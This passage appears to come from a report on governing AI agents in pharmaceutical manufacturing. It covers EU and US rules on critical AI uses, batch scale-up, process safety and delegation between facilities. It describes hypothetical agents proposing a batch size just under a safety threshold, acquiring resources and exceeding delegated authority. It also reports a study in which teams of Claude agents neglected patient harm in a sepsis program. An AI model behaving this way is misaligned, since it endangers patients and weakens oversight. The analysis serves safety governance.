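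Each subgroup also has to be large enough to test properly. The manufacturer would need to test at least 29 vials containing glass, with no misses, to be 95 per cent confident that the classifier catches at least 90 per cent of such vials.

Under this arrangement, an expert approves the pass marks, and someone checks that the classifier is reacting to the defects and not to reflections on the glass. Inspectors can look at the vials it marks as undecided. If the manufacturer changes the lamps or the vial supplier, staff decide whether to repeat the tests and must justify not repeating them.

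In the second example, an agent built on a language model monitors a tablet line and adjusts the speed of the drug feeder to keep the concentration on target. This is also a critical application, so the draft rules the agent out, even if software restricts it to speeds that the quality unit has approved.

Having an operator confirm each change probably would not make the agent acceptable. The draft's rules for critical applications also cover models that only advise a person, which suggests that advising on a critical setting counts as a critical use.

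A neural network like the one in Tian's case study could do the same job and qualify, if its settings stayed fixed during use. The draft would thus treat two systems differently even though they controlled the same feeder within the same limits. A practical reason for this is that a small network is much easier to test across its whole operating range than a language model. But if independent limits and a sensor prevent either system from doing harm, the difference in treatment is harder to defend.

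FDA's draft on minor adjustments contains no such exclusion. A US manufacturer could argue that the agent meets the three conditions, but it would still have to show that the system performs satisfactorily. That would be difficult if the agent sometimes responded differently to identical readings. FDA has not published a decision on a case like this.

A manufacturer that wanted to stay within the EU draft could keep the agent away from the running line. The agent could study data from past batches and suggest a better target for the feeder. Staff would test the suggestion and approve it through change control, and a conventional controller would then apply it. This would be slower, but it would give people time to check the suggestion.

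### Industry's case for language models

IFPMA calls the draft too prescriptive and restrictive. It wants regulators to judge each use by its risk, as they already do elsewhere in drug manufacturing, and to start from existing rules before adding new ones. It also believes regulators may hold digital systems to a higher standard than people because the technology is less familiar. It thinks regulators should measure how well people do a job and expect the same performance from AI.

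IFPMA has an obvious interest in looser rules, but it acknowledges some of the dangers. It warns that the humanlike output of language models could worsen automation bias. It proposes training and qualifying the reviewers and making the responsibility a clear part of their role.

Drapeau adds that drug companies already control many processes that vary. Potency tests that use living cells give somewhat different results each time, and people's work varies too. Manufacturers measure the variation, set limits and monitor the results. Identical answers don't guarantee safety either, because a deterministic model can repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

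This is a good argument against using determinism as the test, but it does not show that language models are ready for critical work. Drapeau himself identifies four of the draft's controls that fit them badly:

- A manufacturer may be unable to prove that its test cases were absent from the model's training data.
- A model's explanation of its answer may not describe how it actually reached that answer.
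- A model can give a high probability to a statement that is false.
- The supplier may change the model without the manufacturer's knowledge.

Some of these problems have partial solutions. A manufacturer could run a fixed copy of an open-weight model on its own computers, which would prevent unannounced changes. It could then test that copy on records written after the model's training ended. The draft already accepts test data collected this way. Neither step would make the model's explanations or confidence more trustworthy.

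Drapeau proposes testing the person and the AI together. A reviewer would qualify to use one version of one system for one task, and would have to qualify again if any of these changed. He compares this with the test manufacturers use for sterile filling, in which operators carry out the whole procedure with a nutrient medium in place of the drug, and any microbial growth reveals a failure. The equivalent test for AI would check whether a reviewer can spot an invented reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure.

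That would be much better evidence than a certificate from a general AI course, but it would show only that the reviewer can find the kinds of error someone thought to include. It would suit document review better than fast process control, where a person has little time to catch a bad adjustment.

### EMA's reconsideration and timetable

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA's notes on a February meeting with industry (EMA, 2026). At the meeting, industry associations asked for a more flexible approach that could include language models in critical applications, with a robust framework for managing the risks. The regulators took no position.

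By May, EMA was openly considering a change. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs its inspectors' working group, said in an interview that the drafting group had to decide whether the text could shift its focus from whether a model is deterministic to how it affects product quality and patient safety, and how a manufacturer can reduce the risks (O'Connell, 2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*).

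EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts presented evidence on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on the second. According to the event page, *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), EMA asked the experts how reliably guardrails can catch invented data or wrong recommendations, what should happen when a guardrail fails, and how much human oversight a system still needs once guardrails are in place. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

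That last question is the most important one for agents. If the answer is yes, the final annex could list the forbidden decisions and allow language models for other decisions, under conditions. This list would be more useful to a factory than a ban on a type of model because it would still make sense as the technology changed.

EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) shows that representatives of three industry and professional associations led all six topics, and the European drug industry's federation, EFPIA, led three of them. These presenters know how factories work, but they were not neutral, because many of their associations' members would benefit from looser rules. EMA had also invited academics and other regulators.

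EMA expected the workshop to produce a report but does not appear to have published one yet. Its target date for the annex has slipped. In February, the target was the end of 2026, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, give early 2027. The two dates may partly reflect different steps, because Drapeau found that the inspectors planned to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November, when Bhandari's article appeared.

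The exclusion of language models is therefore only a proposal, and EMA may soften it. Even a softer annex would not allow an agent to release a batch in the EU, because the Qualified Person's role comes from EU medicines legislation, which a GMP annex cannot override.

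## May an agent decide to produce more?

An agent that isn't allowed to release a batch of medicine could still be allowed to decide how much to make. Whether that is wise depends mostly on how the agent would raise output. Running more batches of the same size doesn't change an approved process, but tripling the size of a batch can make a safe reaction overheat.

### Four ways to raise output

| Way of producing more | What changes | Who must approve it |
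|---|---|---|
| More runs of the same size | Stock builds up, and so does any repeated error | Production managers; the quality unit still reviews each batch |
| Longer continuous runs | Equipment drifts, clogs or gets dirty | The company's quality system within an approved range; beyond it, the regulator may also have to approve |
| Larger batches | Heating, cooling and mixing | The quality unit and, for hazardous processes, safety staff; the regulator may also have to approve |
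| More equipment or materials | More hazardous material on site, more machines to coordinate | Engineering, safety and quality staff; sometimes the regulator |

Repeating an approved batch is usually the safest choice because the company has already shown that the process works at that size. The danger is that an agent can repeat an error before test results reveal it. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant makes one batch a day and test results take five days. If an agent enters a wrong setting on Monday, the plant will have made five bad batches before the first result arrives. A cap on the number of untested batches would limit the loss, much as the injection budget limited the Toronto campaign.

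On a continuous line, a manufacturer can make more by running for longer. EMA's *ICH guideline Q13 on continuous manufacturing of drug substances and drug products* (2023) warns in section 3.2 that some problems appear only in longer runs. Material builds up, equipment warms, filters clog and microbes may grow. Sensors can also foul, so an agent's data may get worse as the risk rises.

The manufacturer could instead run the same line faster, but this changes the timing of everything downstream. In an invented example, a sensor detects badly mixed powder 60 seconds before it reaches a valve, and the software opens the valve after 55 seconds to divert it. If the flow rises by half, the powder arrives after 40 seconds and goes into the product for 15 seconds before the valve opens. The agent would have to retime the valve as well as speed up the feeder, and staff would have to test the new timing.

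Adding equipment is simplest when the manufacturer copies a whole line, because the copy can use the same controls. If it duplicates only one machine, staff have to split the flow evenly between the two machines and synchronize their outputs when they merge. If one agent runs all the lines, however, one wrong instruction could spoil the output of every line.

### Why a larger vessel is harder to cool

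A reaction produces heat throughout the liquid, but a simple vessel loses heat only through its walls. Doubling every dimension of the vessel multiplies its volume, and therefore the heat produced, by eight (2 × 2 × 2), but multiplies the wall area by only four (2 × 2).

More generally, wall area grows with batch size to the power of two-thirds:

| Batch size and heat produced | Wall area | Wall area per kilogram |
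|---|---|---|
| × 1 | × 1 | 100% |
| × 3 | × 2.1 | 69% |
| × 8 | × 4 | 50% |
| × 10 | × 4.6 | 46% |

The figures hold if each kilogram gives off heat at the same rate as before and each square metre of wall removes as much heat as before. Engineers can change both, for example by adding cooling coils or feeding in an ingredient more slowly. A slower feed can solve the safety problem, but it also keeps the material hot for longer, which may produce more impurities.

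An agent can do this arithmetic instantly. It is less likely to have data on how well a particular vessel cools or mixes at the new size, because nobody has measured it yet. Data from hundreds of small batches may not reveal the problem, since the small vessel always had enough wall area to remove the heat.

### Which changes go to the regulator

Each approved medicine has a file that describes how the company makes it. FDA's *Q12 Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2021) uses the term "established conditions" for the parts of the file that are necessary to assure quality. They are legally binding, and a company that changes one must tell the regulator (section 3.2.1). How and when it must do so depends on the risk.

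EMA's *ICH guideline Q12* matches the US and EU categories. The US categories come from section 314.70 of the federal rules, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (eCFR).

| Risk | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| High | FDA approves the change before the company distributes the product (314.70(b)) | Type II |
| Moderate | The company notifies FDA at least 30 days before distribution (314.70(c)) | Type IB |
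| Low | The company notifies FDA by the time distribution starts (314.70(c)(6)) or in its next annual report (314.70(d)) | Type IA |

Both systems use a factor of ten as a dividing line for batch size in common products, but they measure it from different starting points. In the United States, FDA's *SUPAC-IR* (1995), which covers tablets and capsules that release their drug quickly, measures from the pilot batch or the batch the company used in studies on people. A company can report an increase to as much as ten times that size in its annual report if the equipment works on the same principles and the procedures stay the same. A larger increase needs a supplement, a separate filing to FDA.

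The European Commission's *Guidelines on the details of the various categories of variation* (2025) have applied since 15 January 2026. Entry Q.II.b.4 classifies an increase of up to tenfold over the originally approved batch size as Type IA, so the company can make the change first and notify the authorities within 12 months. This applies only to quick-release oral medicines and non-sterile solutions, and excludes biological products. The company also needs validation results from at least three batches of the new size, or a plan to obtain them. An increase of more than tenfold is Type IB. If the change requires a new study of how the body absorbs the drug, it is Type II.

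Whether an increase is within the limit can depend on which batch it is measured against. Suppose a company tested a 25 kg batch of tablets on people, won approval for 100 kg batches and now wants to make 300 kg (invented figures). The new batch is three times the approved size, which is well within the EU limit, but 12 times the test batch, which exceeds the US limit.

The EU entry also prevents a company from scaling up without limit through repeated tenfold increases. Under condition 7, the new size must be within ten times the size in the original authorisation, or the size after a later change that went through a stricter procedure than Type IA. A company authorised at 100 kg could therefore use the Type IA procedure to go to 1,000 kg, but not to go from there to 10,000 kg.

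An agent that may raise the batch size by 10 per cent at a time can triple it in 12 steps, none of which looks large. The software should therefore limit the total increase from the last size that a person reviewed.

For active ingredients, entry Q.I.a.3 has no tenfold threshold. A company can increase the batch size of a chemical, non-sterile ingredient as a Type IA change if, among other conditions, it has test results from at least two batches of the new size and has reviewed its impurity controls. In the United States, a company needs prior approval to change how it makes the ingredient if the change may affect impurities (314.70(b)(2)(iv)).

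Continuous manufacturing allows an agent more freedom to decide how much to produce. Under sections 2.2 and 4.3 of the Q13 guideline, a company can define a batch by its run time and ask the regulator to approve a range. The company can then change the batch size within that range under its own quality system. For example, a line that makes 20 kg an hour might have approval for runs of 12 to 36 hours, or 240 to 720 kg (these figures are also invented). An agent could choose 30 hours for the next batch if the company had authorized it to do so.

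But the company has to define the intended size of each batch before manufacturing begins, so the agent could not extend a run in its 29th hour because it looked good. The restriction is sensible because the temptation to extend a run is strongest when nothing seems wrong and the problems of a longer run have yet to appear.

### Limits on what a site may hold or make

Some limits depend on the total amount of material, whatever the batch size. In the US, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR, 29 CFR 1910.119) sets workplace safety rules for processes that could cause a catastrophic release, fire or explosion. The rules apply when a process involves at least a listed quantity of certain chemicals. For flammable liquids with a flashpoint below 37.8 °C, the threshold is 10,000 pounds (about 4,536 kg) in one location, with exceptions for some fuels and storage tanks.

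Vessels count as one process if they are connected, or close enough together that a hazardous chemical in one could be involved in a release. An agent could therefore bring a site under these rules by ordering more solvent or filling a second reactor beside the first, even if the reactions stay the same.

Once the rules apply, the employer must record the maximum intended inventory, which is the most material it plans to have in the process (paragraph (d)(2)(i)(C)). A team must analyse the hazards, and at least one member must be an employee with experience of that particular process. An agent could help the team but could not replace that employee.

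Later changes go through management of change (paragraph (l)), the safety counterpart of change control. Before any change except a like-for-like replacement, the employer must consider:

- the technical reason for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes to operating procedures
- how long the change will last
- who has to authorise it.

Before the process starts up, the employer must inform workers whose tasks will change and train them. If the employer modifies the plant enough to alter the recorded safety information, it must also carry out a safety review before introducing hazardous chemicals (paragraph (i)). The rules let the employer decide who authorises a change, so a company that wants a human to make this decision should name that person in its procedure.

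Other limits come from outside the plant. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production quotas for the most tightly controlled substances, including strong opioids, and gives each manufacturer a share. A company can apply for more, but nobody inside it can authorize production above its quota. Routinely scheduled batches of normal size could add up to more than the quota, so the software has to keep a running total that includes batches in progress as well as finished ones.

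### An invented example: from 100 kg to 300 kg

A company in the United States makes an active ingredient in 100 kg batches and sells it there and in the EU. It makes four batches a month, but orders rise from 400 kg to 900 kg a month. The reactor can complete only six batches a month, or 600 kg. The site also has a larger reactor of the same shape, so the company's agent proposes using it to make three 300 kg batches a month instead.

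| Stage | What the agent may do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting some of the demand now | Schedule up to six 100 kg batches a month | The production manager, who set that limit in advance |
| Choosing a new size | Calculate heat, materials and costs for several sizes | Process engineers, who check the calculations |
| Safety | Draft the documents for the hazard analysis | The hazard team and the manager who authorises changes |
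| Quality | Draft the new master record and a validation plan | The quality unit |
| Regulators | Draft the notifications or applications | The company's regulatory staff, and FDA if prior approval is needed |
| Routine production | Schedule 300 kg batches up to an approved monthly total | The production manager sets the total; the quality unit reviews each batch |

The engineers find that the 300 kg reaction would produce heat faster than its vessel could remove it. At its peak, the 100 kg reaction gives off 30 kilowatts, and its vessel can remove 40. The 300 kg reaction would give off 90, but the larger vessel could remove only about 83. Without other changes, the largest batch that the walls could cool would be about 237 kg, with no safety margin.

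The agent suggests adding the reactive ingredient over a longer period. Making the addition 44 per cent longer would lower the peak to about 62 kilowatts and restore the original ratio of cooling to heat. But the material would stay hot for longer, so the quality unit asks for tests to see whether the impurities change.

The solvent raises a second issue. Each 100 kg batch uses 1,600 kg of a flammable solvent, all of it in the reactor at once. A 300 kg batch would use 4,800 kg, above the 4,536 kg threshold at which the federal safety rules apply. The company would then have to complete a full hazard analysis, write operating procedures and train the operators before running the larger batch.

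A 280 kg batch would use 4,480 kg and stay just below the threshold. An agent told to minimise delay might well propose that size, although the fire hazard would be almost the same. The company should therefore require a safety review for any large increase in hazardous material, whether or not it crosses the legal threshold. The agent should show reviewers which thresholds affected its choice.

Once the trial batches pass, EU and US requirements differ. In the EU, the change is Type IA if the impurities are unaffected and the other conditions hold, and the authorities may not hear of it for up to a year. In the United States, the company must assess the effects of the change before it distributes any product, and it needs FDA's prior approval if the slower addition may alter the impurities. Ron (2025) notes in a conference presentation that if the company files several changes in one supplement,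 the strictest category applies to all of them.

The EU result shows that a company cannot rely on the regulator to catch a mistake before it affects patients. After a Type IA change, patients may take medicine from the larger batches before any authority has examined the file. The people in the company who approve the change are therefore the last to review it before it takes effect.

### The case for letting agents scale up

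An agent that monitors orders could respond to a coming shortage within minutes, while a committee might not meet for a week. A shortage can harm patients who depend on a medicine as much as a bad batch can.

Regulators already accept that needless approvals have drawbacks. In *Recommendations on Scale-Up and Postapproval Changes Guidances for Industry* (2026), FDA requests comments on SUPAC-IR and related documents as it considers updating them. The agency credits these documents with reducing delays in distribution and letting its staff concentrate on the riskiest changes.

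PhRMA, a US trade group, asked FDA to let companies rely more on their manufacturing experience to justify easier reporting, according to *Pharma groups say SUPAC guidelines should be updated, better aligned with ICH* (Eglovitch, 2026). The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance complained that the SUPAC guidance fits poorly with continuous manufacturing and real-time testing. These groups wanted flexibility for companies, not for AI agents, and a company can have good reasons to want fewer filings and still have people make its decisions.

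The Q12 guideline contains two ideas that would suit agents better than a general relaxation of the rules. One is a change protocol that the company and the regulator agree in advance (section 4). It describes a planned change, the tests that will show whether it is safe and the results needed to pass. If the change passes, the company can usually make it with less regulatory review. The company can also write a protocol for repeated use. An agent could schedule the tests and compile the results. A person would still have to judge whether anything learned since the agreement has raised the risk, because the reduced review no longer applies if it has.

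The other idea is to base the established conditions mainly on a process's outputs instead of every input setting (section 3.2.3.1). The guideline suggests this for steps with feedback controls or optimisation algorithms. A controller could then adjust more settings without a filing, as long as the company monitors everything that could affect quality. This is hardest during a scale-up, because factors that didn't affect quality in a smaller vessel may affect it in a larger one.

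Speed is a weaker reason to let an agent approve large increases than it first appears. In the 100 kg example, most of the delay would come from trial batches, hazard analysis and training, which the agent would still need even if it could approve its own proposal. Self-approval would save only the time people take to decide. FDA can also speed up its review for public health reasons (314.70(b)(4)), although the rule sets no deadline for an expedited decision.

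### The case for a fixed ceiling

A mistake in a larger batch affects more people. If each tablet contains 50 milligrams of the drug, 100 kg is enough for two million tablets and 300 kg for six million. Three separate batches would limit the damage, but only if the company waits for the result of one batch before starting the next. An agent that runs them back to back to save time loses much of that advantage.

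Overproduction is also hard to undo. The company can correct a wrong forecast, but it must still store, sell or destroy the extra material it has already made. If a fault is found after the product has shipped, staff have to trace the product through wholesalers and pharmacies, and patients may already have taken some of it.

An agent that can raise output tends to gain control of resources such as money, storage space, machine time and hazardous materials. This can happen without any bad motive, because making more requires more of these resources. OpenAI's October 2025 rules required explicit authorisation for acquiring resources, and a production target should not count as that authorisation.

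If the ceiling on production is too low, the plant may run short while the agent waits for someone to raise it, so the company needs a person on call who can. But these problems are easier to see and correct than those caused by a ceiling that is too high.

People should let an agent choose how much to make within a range they have tested and approved, but they should decide every extension of that range themselves. The range should limit the size of each batch or run, the total made in a month, the number of untested batches and the amount of hazardous material on site, because an agent that respects only the batch limit could still overfill a warehouse. Software outside the agent's control should enforce all four limits.

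Reducing output needs less supervision than increasing it, but it still needs some. Under the Q13 guideline, a shorter run on the same equipment generally adds no risk, but making a batch smaller than its approved size can require a notification in the EU. An agent should be free to propose a smaller batch or cancel one that has not started. Once material is in the vessel, stopping early is safe only if the process can reach its safe end state.

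## May an agent direct another facility?

A drug company whose plant is at full capacity can have more medicine made elsewhere, and a laboratory that lacks an instrument can send its samples to one that has it. An agent could arrange either within minutes. How far its authority should extend beyond making the arrangement depends on what the other site has agreed to and who there can refuse the agent's instructions.

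### Requests, commands and process changes

| What the agent does | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a service | "Please measure these 20 samples by Friday" | The receiving site, each time |
| Sends a command | "Set oven 3 to 80 °C" | The receiving site, in advance, by choosing which commands its equipment will obey |
| Changes an approved process | "Dry every batch at 80 °C instead of 70 °C" | The receiving site's quality unit, and often the product's owner and the regulator |

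When an agent sends another facility a request, such as a paid order to a cloud laboratory, people who know the equipment decide whether to carry it out, whereas a command takes effect before anyone there has considered it. A process change affects every later batch, including those made after the agent has moved on.

If the receiving site's own agent automatically accepts whatever a partner requests, those requests work as commands. When nobody at the receiving site has to act before the equipment moves, the site should treat the message as a command, even if the software labels it a request.

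### Why authority stops at the site boundary

Suppose two sites own the same model of reactor. Engineers at the first site have measured how well theirs cools and allow an agent to heat it to 80 °C. The second site has warmer cooling water, and its only night-shift technician has never run the process. The same command could be safe at the first site but dangerous at the second, and the agent's record at the first site would not show the difference. The deviation classifier that underrated incidents at a packaging site failed for a similar reason.

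A manufacturing licence covers particular premises and activities, so one facility's licence does not extend to another. A site licensed only to make tablets cannot legally fill sterile vials for a partner, however good the partner's plan is.

The sending agent also knows only what the other site reports. The data may not show that a technician has opened a machine to clear a jam. The receiving site should therefore keep control of its own interlocks. In *LAP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that use scientific instruments, for example, a research agent plans the experiment and sends tasks, but each instrument has a separate agent that controls its interlocks, calibration and bookings. A coordinator in each laboratory checks for hazards that arise when a sample moves between instruments.

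If an experiment were split between two laboratories, each laboratory's coordinator might see only its own part. The first laboratory might dissolve a sample in a flammable solvent and the second might dry it in an oven. Each laboratory could normally do its step safely, but somebody would have to tell the second about the solvent before it heated the sample.

### Quality agreements and contract manufacturers

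Drug companies have long hired other firms to make or test their products. They divide the work in a quality agreement, a written contract that states who tests the ingredients, who approves changes and who investigates problems. EU GMP requires a written contract for outsourced work, and FDA recommends a quality agreement.

The product's owner remains responsible despite the agreement. FDA's warning letter *Private Label Skin Care, Inc. MARCS-CMS 715880* (2025) describes a Californian company whose contract manufacturer reported raised levels of impurities in a product. The company kept distributing the affected batches and recalled them only after a teleconference with FDA. FDA regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer and holds the owner responsible for quality "regardless of agreements in place". The owner's quality unit must approve or reject what the contractor makes.

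The contractor has its own duties under GMP, so the owner's agent could not send it a new drying temperature until the quality units at both companies had considered the change. Within an existing agreement, the agent could order batches up to an agreed volume and collect the test results. It should also pass any warning from the contractor straight to the owner's quality unit, because a warning left unread in the agent's files would put the owner in the same position as the Californian company.

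Companies that let agents place such orders should specify in the agreement which agents may send orders, how the contractor can confirm that an order is genuine, and who at the contractor may refuse it.

### The UK's control sites

Some new medicines last only seconds or minutes, or suit only one patient, so staff have to make them where they treat the patient. According to the UK government's overview, *Human medicines Modular Manufacture and Point of Care regulations 2025* (2025), a single product could need hundreds of manufacturing sites in the UK alone.

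*The Human Medicines (Amendment) (Modular Manufacture and Point of Care) Regulations 2025* (2025) allow one licence holder to supervise all these sites from a control site. They also cover modular manufacture, which takes place in relocatable units. The rules came into force on 23 July 2025. Two months later, the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, wrote in *Decentralised manufacturing emerging considerations* (2025) that it was at the start of implementing them.

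For each product, the licence holder keeps a master file that describes the sites, manufacturing steps, supervision and product release. Under regulation 29B, it can add a point-of-care site to the file without applying to the regulator, but it cannot change the manufacturing steps, the arrangements for supervision or its procedure for approving new sites without applying. The regulator receives a summary of changes once a year, so a newly added hospital could be making medicine for months before the regulator hears of it.

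This gives the control site's staff a great deal of responsibility. Under MHRA's GMP guideline *Decentralised manufacture*, key people, including the head of production and the Qualified Person, should take part in opening sites, reviewing their suitability and closing them.

A Qualified Person certifies a batch from a modular unit before distribution, as in an ordinary factory. A point-of-care product may not last long enough for that, so a designated person at the hospital, who did not make the product and is not treating the patient, checks the records before anyone administers it. The Qualified Person makes the final assessment afterwards.

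### What an agent at a control site could decide

The regulations do not mention AI agents. The following division is one that would fit the duties they and the guideline give to people.

| Decision | What the agent could do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a site | Check training, equipment and software records | The head of production and the Qualified Person |
| Supplying a site | Send approved materials and schedule calibration | Control-site staff, who set the limits in advance |
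| Pausing a site | Block new batches when readings leave their approved range | Staff decide what to do with a batch in progress and when to resume |
| Changing the process | Compare results between sites and draft a proposal | Quality staff, and the regulator where the change needs an application |
| Releasing a product | Assemble the records | The designated person at the hospital or the Qualified Person |

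The case for letting an agent act alone is strongest when the action is a pause. Suppose a control site supervises 40 hospitals, and three of them report odd pressure readings from the same lot of filters. An agent could spot the pattern and block that lot at all 40 within seconds, while a person might need hours to compare the reports.

But a pause can also do harm, because a surgeon may already have removed the cells that staff will use to make a patient's treatment. The agent should therefore block only batches that have not started. It should also alert a named person at each hospital, who can follow a procedure agreed in advance for patients already under treatment.

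Restarting a site needs more caution. If the regulator has suspended a site, regulation 27A bars the licence holder from approving it again without an application. If an agent maintains the list of active sites, software should prevent it from changing the entry for a suspended site.

Software updates need similar protection, because an agent that installed a new version of the control software at all 40 hospitals at once could change the process everywhere. The guideline lists control of software versions among the things that keep production consistent between sites. A company could limit the damage from a bad update by trying it at one hospital first.

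### Plans and trials that link laboratories

Most published work on linking research laboratories only describes plans. The clearest demonstration is still the laser-materials network, which joined five self-driving laboratories.

In the United States, a grassroots network called the Autonomous Interconnected Science Lab Ecosystem (AISLE) wants to connect what its founders called "isolated islands". In its latest roadmap, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that two technical standards have emerged in the past year. The Model Context Protocol connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent connects agents to each other across suppliers and institutions. Software built on these standards already gives agents access to supercomputers and instruments.

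The US Department of Energy sponsored the roadmap under a contract for a testbed that runs "from lab bench to supercomputer". A federal programme, the Genesis Mission, has also put robotic laboratories at the centre of national science strategy. Yet the roadmap schedules links between institutions, and the rules to govern them, for mid-2027 onwards. The roadmap also cites a study of agents in everyday use, which found that most run only a few steps before a person intervenes.

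Gilad Kusne and Austin McDannald of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have proposed ways for AI to coordinate whole materials laboratories. Gaulin describes two designs in *Multi-Agent AI Could Coordinate Future Autonomous Materials Labs*. In one, a central agent manages all the instruments. In the other, low-level agents each manage an instrument or task, and higher-level agents assign the work and redirect it when equipment fails. Kusne and McDannald consider it risky to let language models control equipment directly. They suggest using the models to communicate with people and leaving the instruments to more interpretable systems that incorporate physics.

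*OpenAaaS* (2026) presents a framework for sharing computing, data and experimental services in materials research. It would let a national laboratory, a company and a university join one network without handing control to a central operator.

| Project | What exists | Who approves work at a site |
|---|---|---|
| Laser-materials network | Demonstrated with real experiments | The partners, who agreed beforehand to take part |
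| AISLE | Connecting standards in use; links between institutions planned | To be settled with the governance rules |
| NIST materials laboratories | Proposed | People, at defined approval points |
| *OpenAaaS* | A software framework; the wider network is a vision | Each site, which chooses its services and clients |
| *LAP* | Proposed | The instrument's agent and the laboratory's coordinator |

None of these projects shows an agent directing a site that had not agreed to work with it. *OpenAaaS* handles authority best, because a site that chooses its own clients and services can also withdraw them.

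### Can the receiving site tell who authorised a request?

A laboratory that receives a request from an outside agent needs to know which organisation runs the agent, which person authorised the work, what that approval covers and whether it is still valid. Agents have no settled way to show this. *Architecture for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* (2026), an early draft circulated through the IETF, the internet standards body, describes agents that delegate tasks to each other without any consistent record of the human behind them or the limits of their authority.

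In a February 2026 NIST paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. They asked how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, and how a log could link that action to a person's approval. NIST has since argued that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. An agent that uses a scientist's login would not meet these requirements.

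Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a conference session, that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In November, the demonstration project was still at the planning stage. Booth and colleagues plan to concentrate at first on agents within an organisation and exclude external agents from untrusted sources, which are the hardest case.

The problem is much easier inside one laboratory, as the Toronto system shows. Liu and colleagues explain that the system attributes every record to both the agent and the researcher who owns the project. A second laboratory would need that information in a form it could check itself, such as a digitally signed approval.

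*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) tests one arrangement in a simulation of eight organisations. Each organisation certifies its own agents, and only one liaison agent in each may contact other organisations. A laboratory that adopted this layout would have a single point of outside contact to secure. However, the simulated agents handled tasks such as admissions and financial aid, not equipment, and the security tests used only two of the eight organisations.

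The receiving site has to check each request against its own limits as well as verify the sender, because even a perfect identity system would not catch a bad request from a legitimate agent. If an agent requests the wrong temperature because of a misleading sentence in a data file, the request will still carry a valid signature.

### Can a sub-agent have more authority than its sender?

An agent often passes part of a job to another agent, called a sub-agent. If the sub-agent belongs to another site, it can usually access equipment that the sender cannot. The sender could then get the sub-agent to do something the sender has no authority to do. Computer security specialists call this the confused deputy problem.

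A receiving site can prevent it by allowing only actions that appear on every list of permissions along the way:

*P* = *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ … ∩ *S*ₙ ∩ *R*

Here *S*₁ is the set of actions that a person authorised the first agent to request, *S*₂ is the set that the first agent passed on to the second, and so on. *R* is the set that the receiving site allows for that partner. ∩ means "only what both sets contain", so each added agent can reduce the permitted set *P* but never enlarge it.

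Suppose a chemist authorises an agent to request measurements and dilutions. The partner site's agent can measure, dilute and heat samples, but the site lets outside partners request only measurements and heating. The chemist's agent may therefore request only measurements. The site must refuse a request to heat a sample because the chemist never authorised heating, even though the site's agent can do it and the site's rules allow partners to request it.

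Budgets need a different rule. If an agent with a budget of 20 runs gives each of three sub-agents the same limit, they can all obey it and still use 60 runs in total. The agent has to divide the 20 runs among them, or all three have to count their runs against one shared limit of 20.

OpenAI's October 2025 rule that sub-agents must keep to the original scope had the same aim, but it relied on the models to follow it. To enforce the rule in software, the receiving site has to see the whole chain of approvals, which is difficult with current tools. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, a trade article, points out that common methods for acting on someone's behalf do not fully cover cases where one agent delegates to a second, which then calls a third. Until better tools exist, a site could refuse any request that has passed through more than one agent.

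### Teams of agents check less

Agents can all have the correct permissions without any of them looking at the work as a whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used five of Anthropic's Claude models to compare single agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, so the results showed which one they favoured. With the model Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

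The researchers then examined whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the harm to patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often than agents working alone. Many kept to their own part of the job even when they saw a problem they would have dealt with on their own.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
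|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the coders and had responsibility for the whole system and the power to change any part of it. Having the agents review each other's work did not close the gap, and neither did telling every coder that they were responsible for safety or requiring coders to report concerns to the manager.

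In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A laboratory therefore cannot assume that a model whose agents work well together on one job will do so on another. The explanation was also weaker here, because testing, noticing and fixing consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

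Both tasks involved software, and all the agents worked in one shared set of files. Agents at separate sites would see less of each other's work, so the problem could be worse. The remedy is also harder to copy, because Srinivasan and colleagues let the safety lead rewrite anything, and no site should let an outsider rewrite its process. A lead for work across several sites could instead stop a transfer or hold a batch and leave corrections to each site. That lead should be a person, or an agent that reports to a named person.

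### Who is liable when a remote instruction causes harm?

FDA's position on contractors determines who is accountable to the regulator, not who compensates an injured person. Suppose an agent at one company sends a faulty command to a partner's plant in the EU, and a reactor overheats, burns a technician and ruins a batch.

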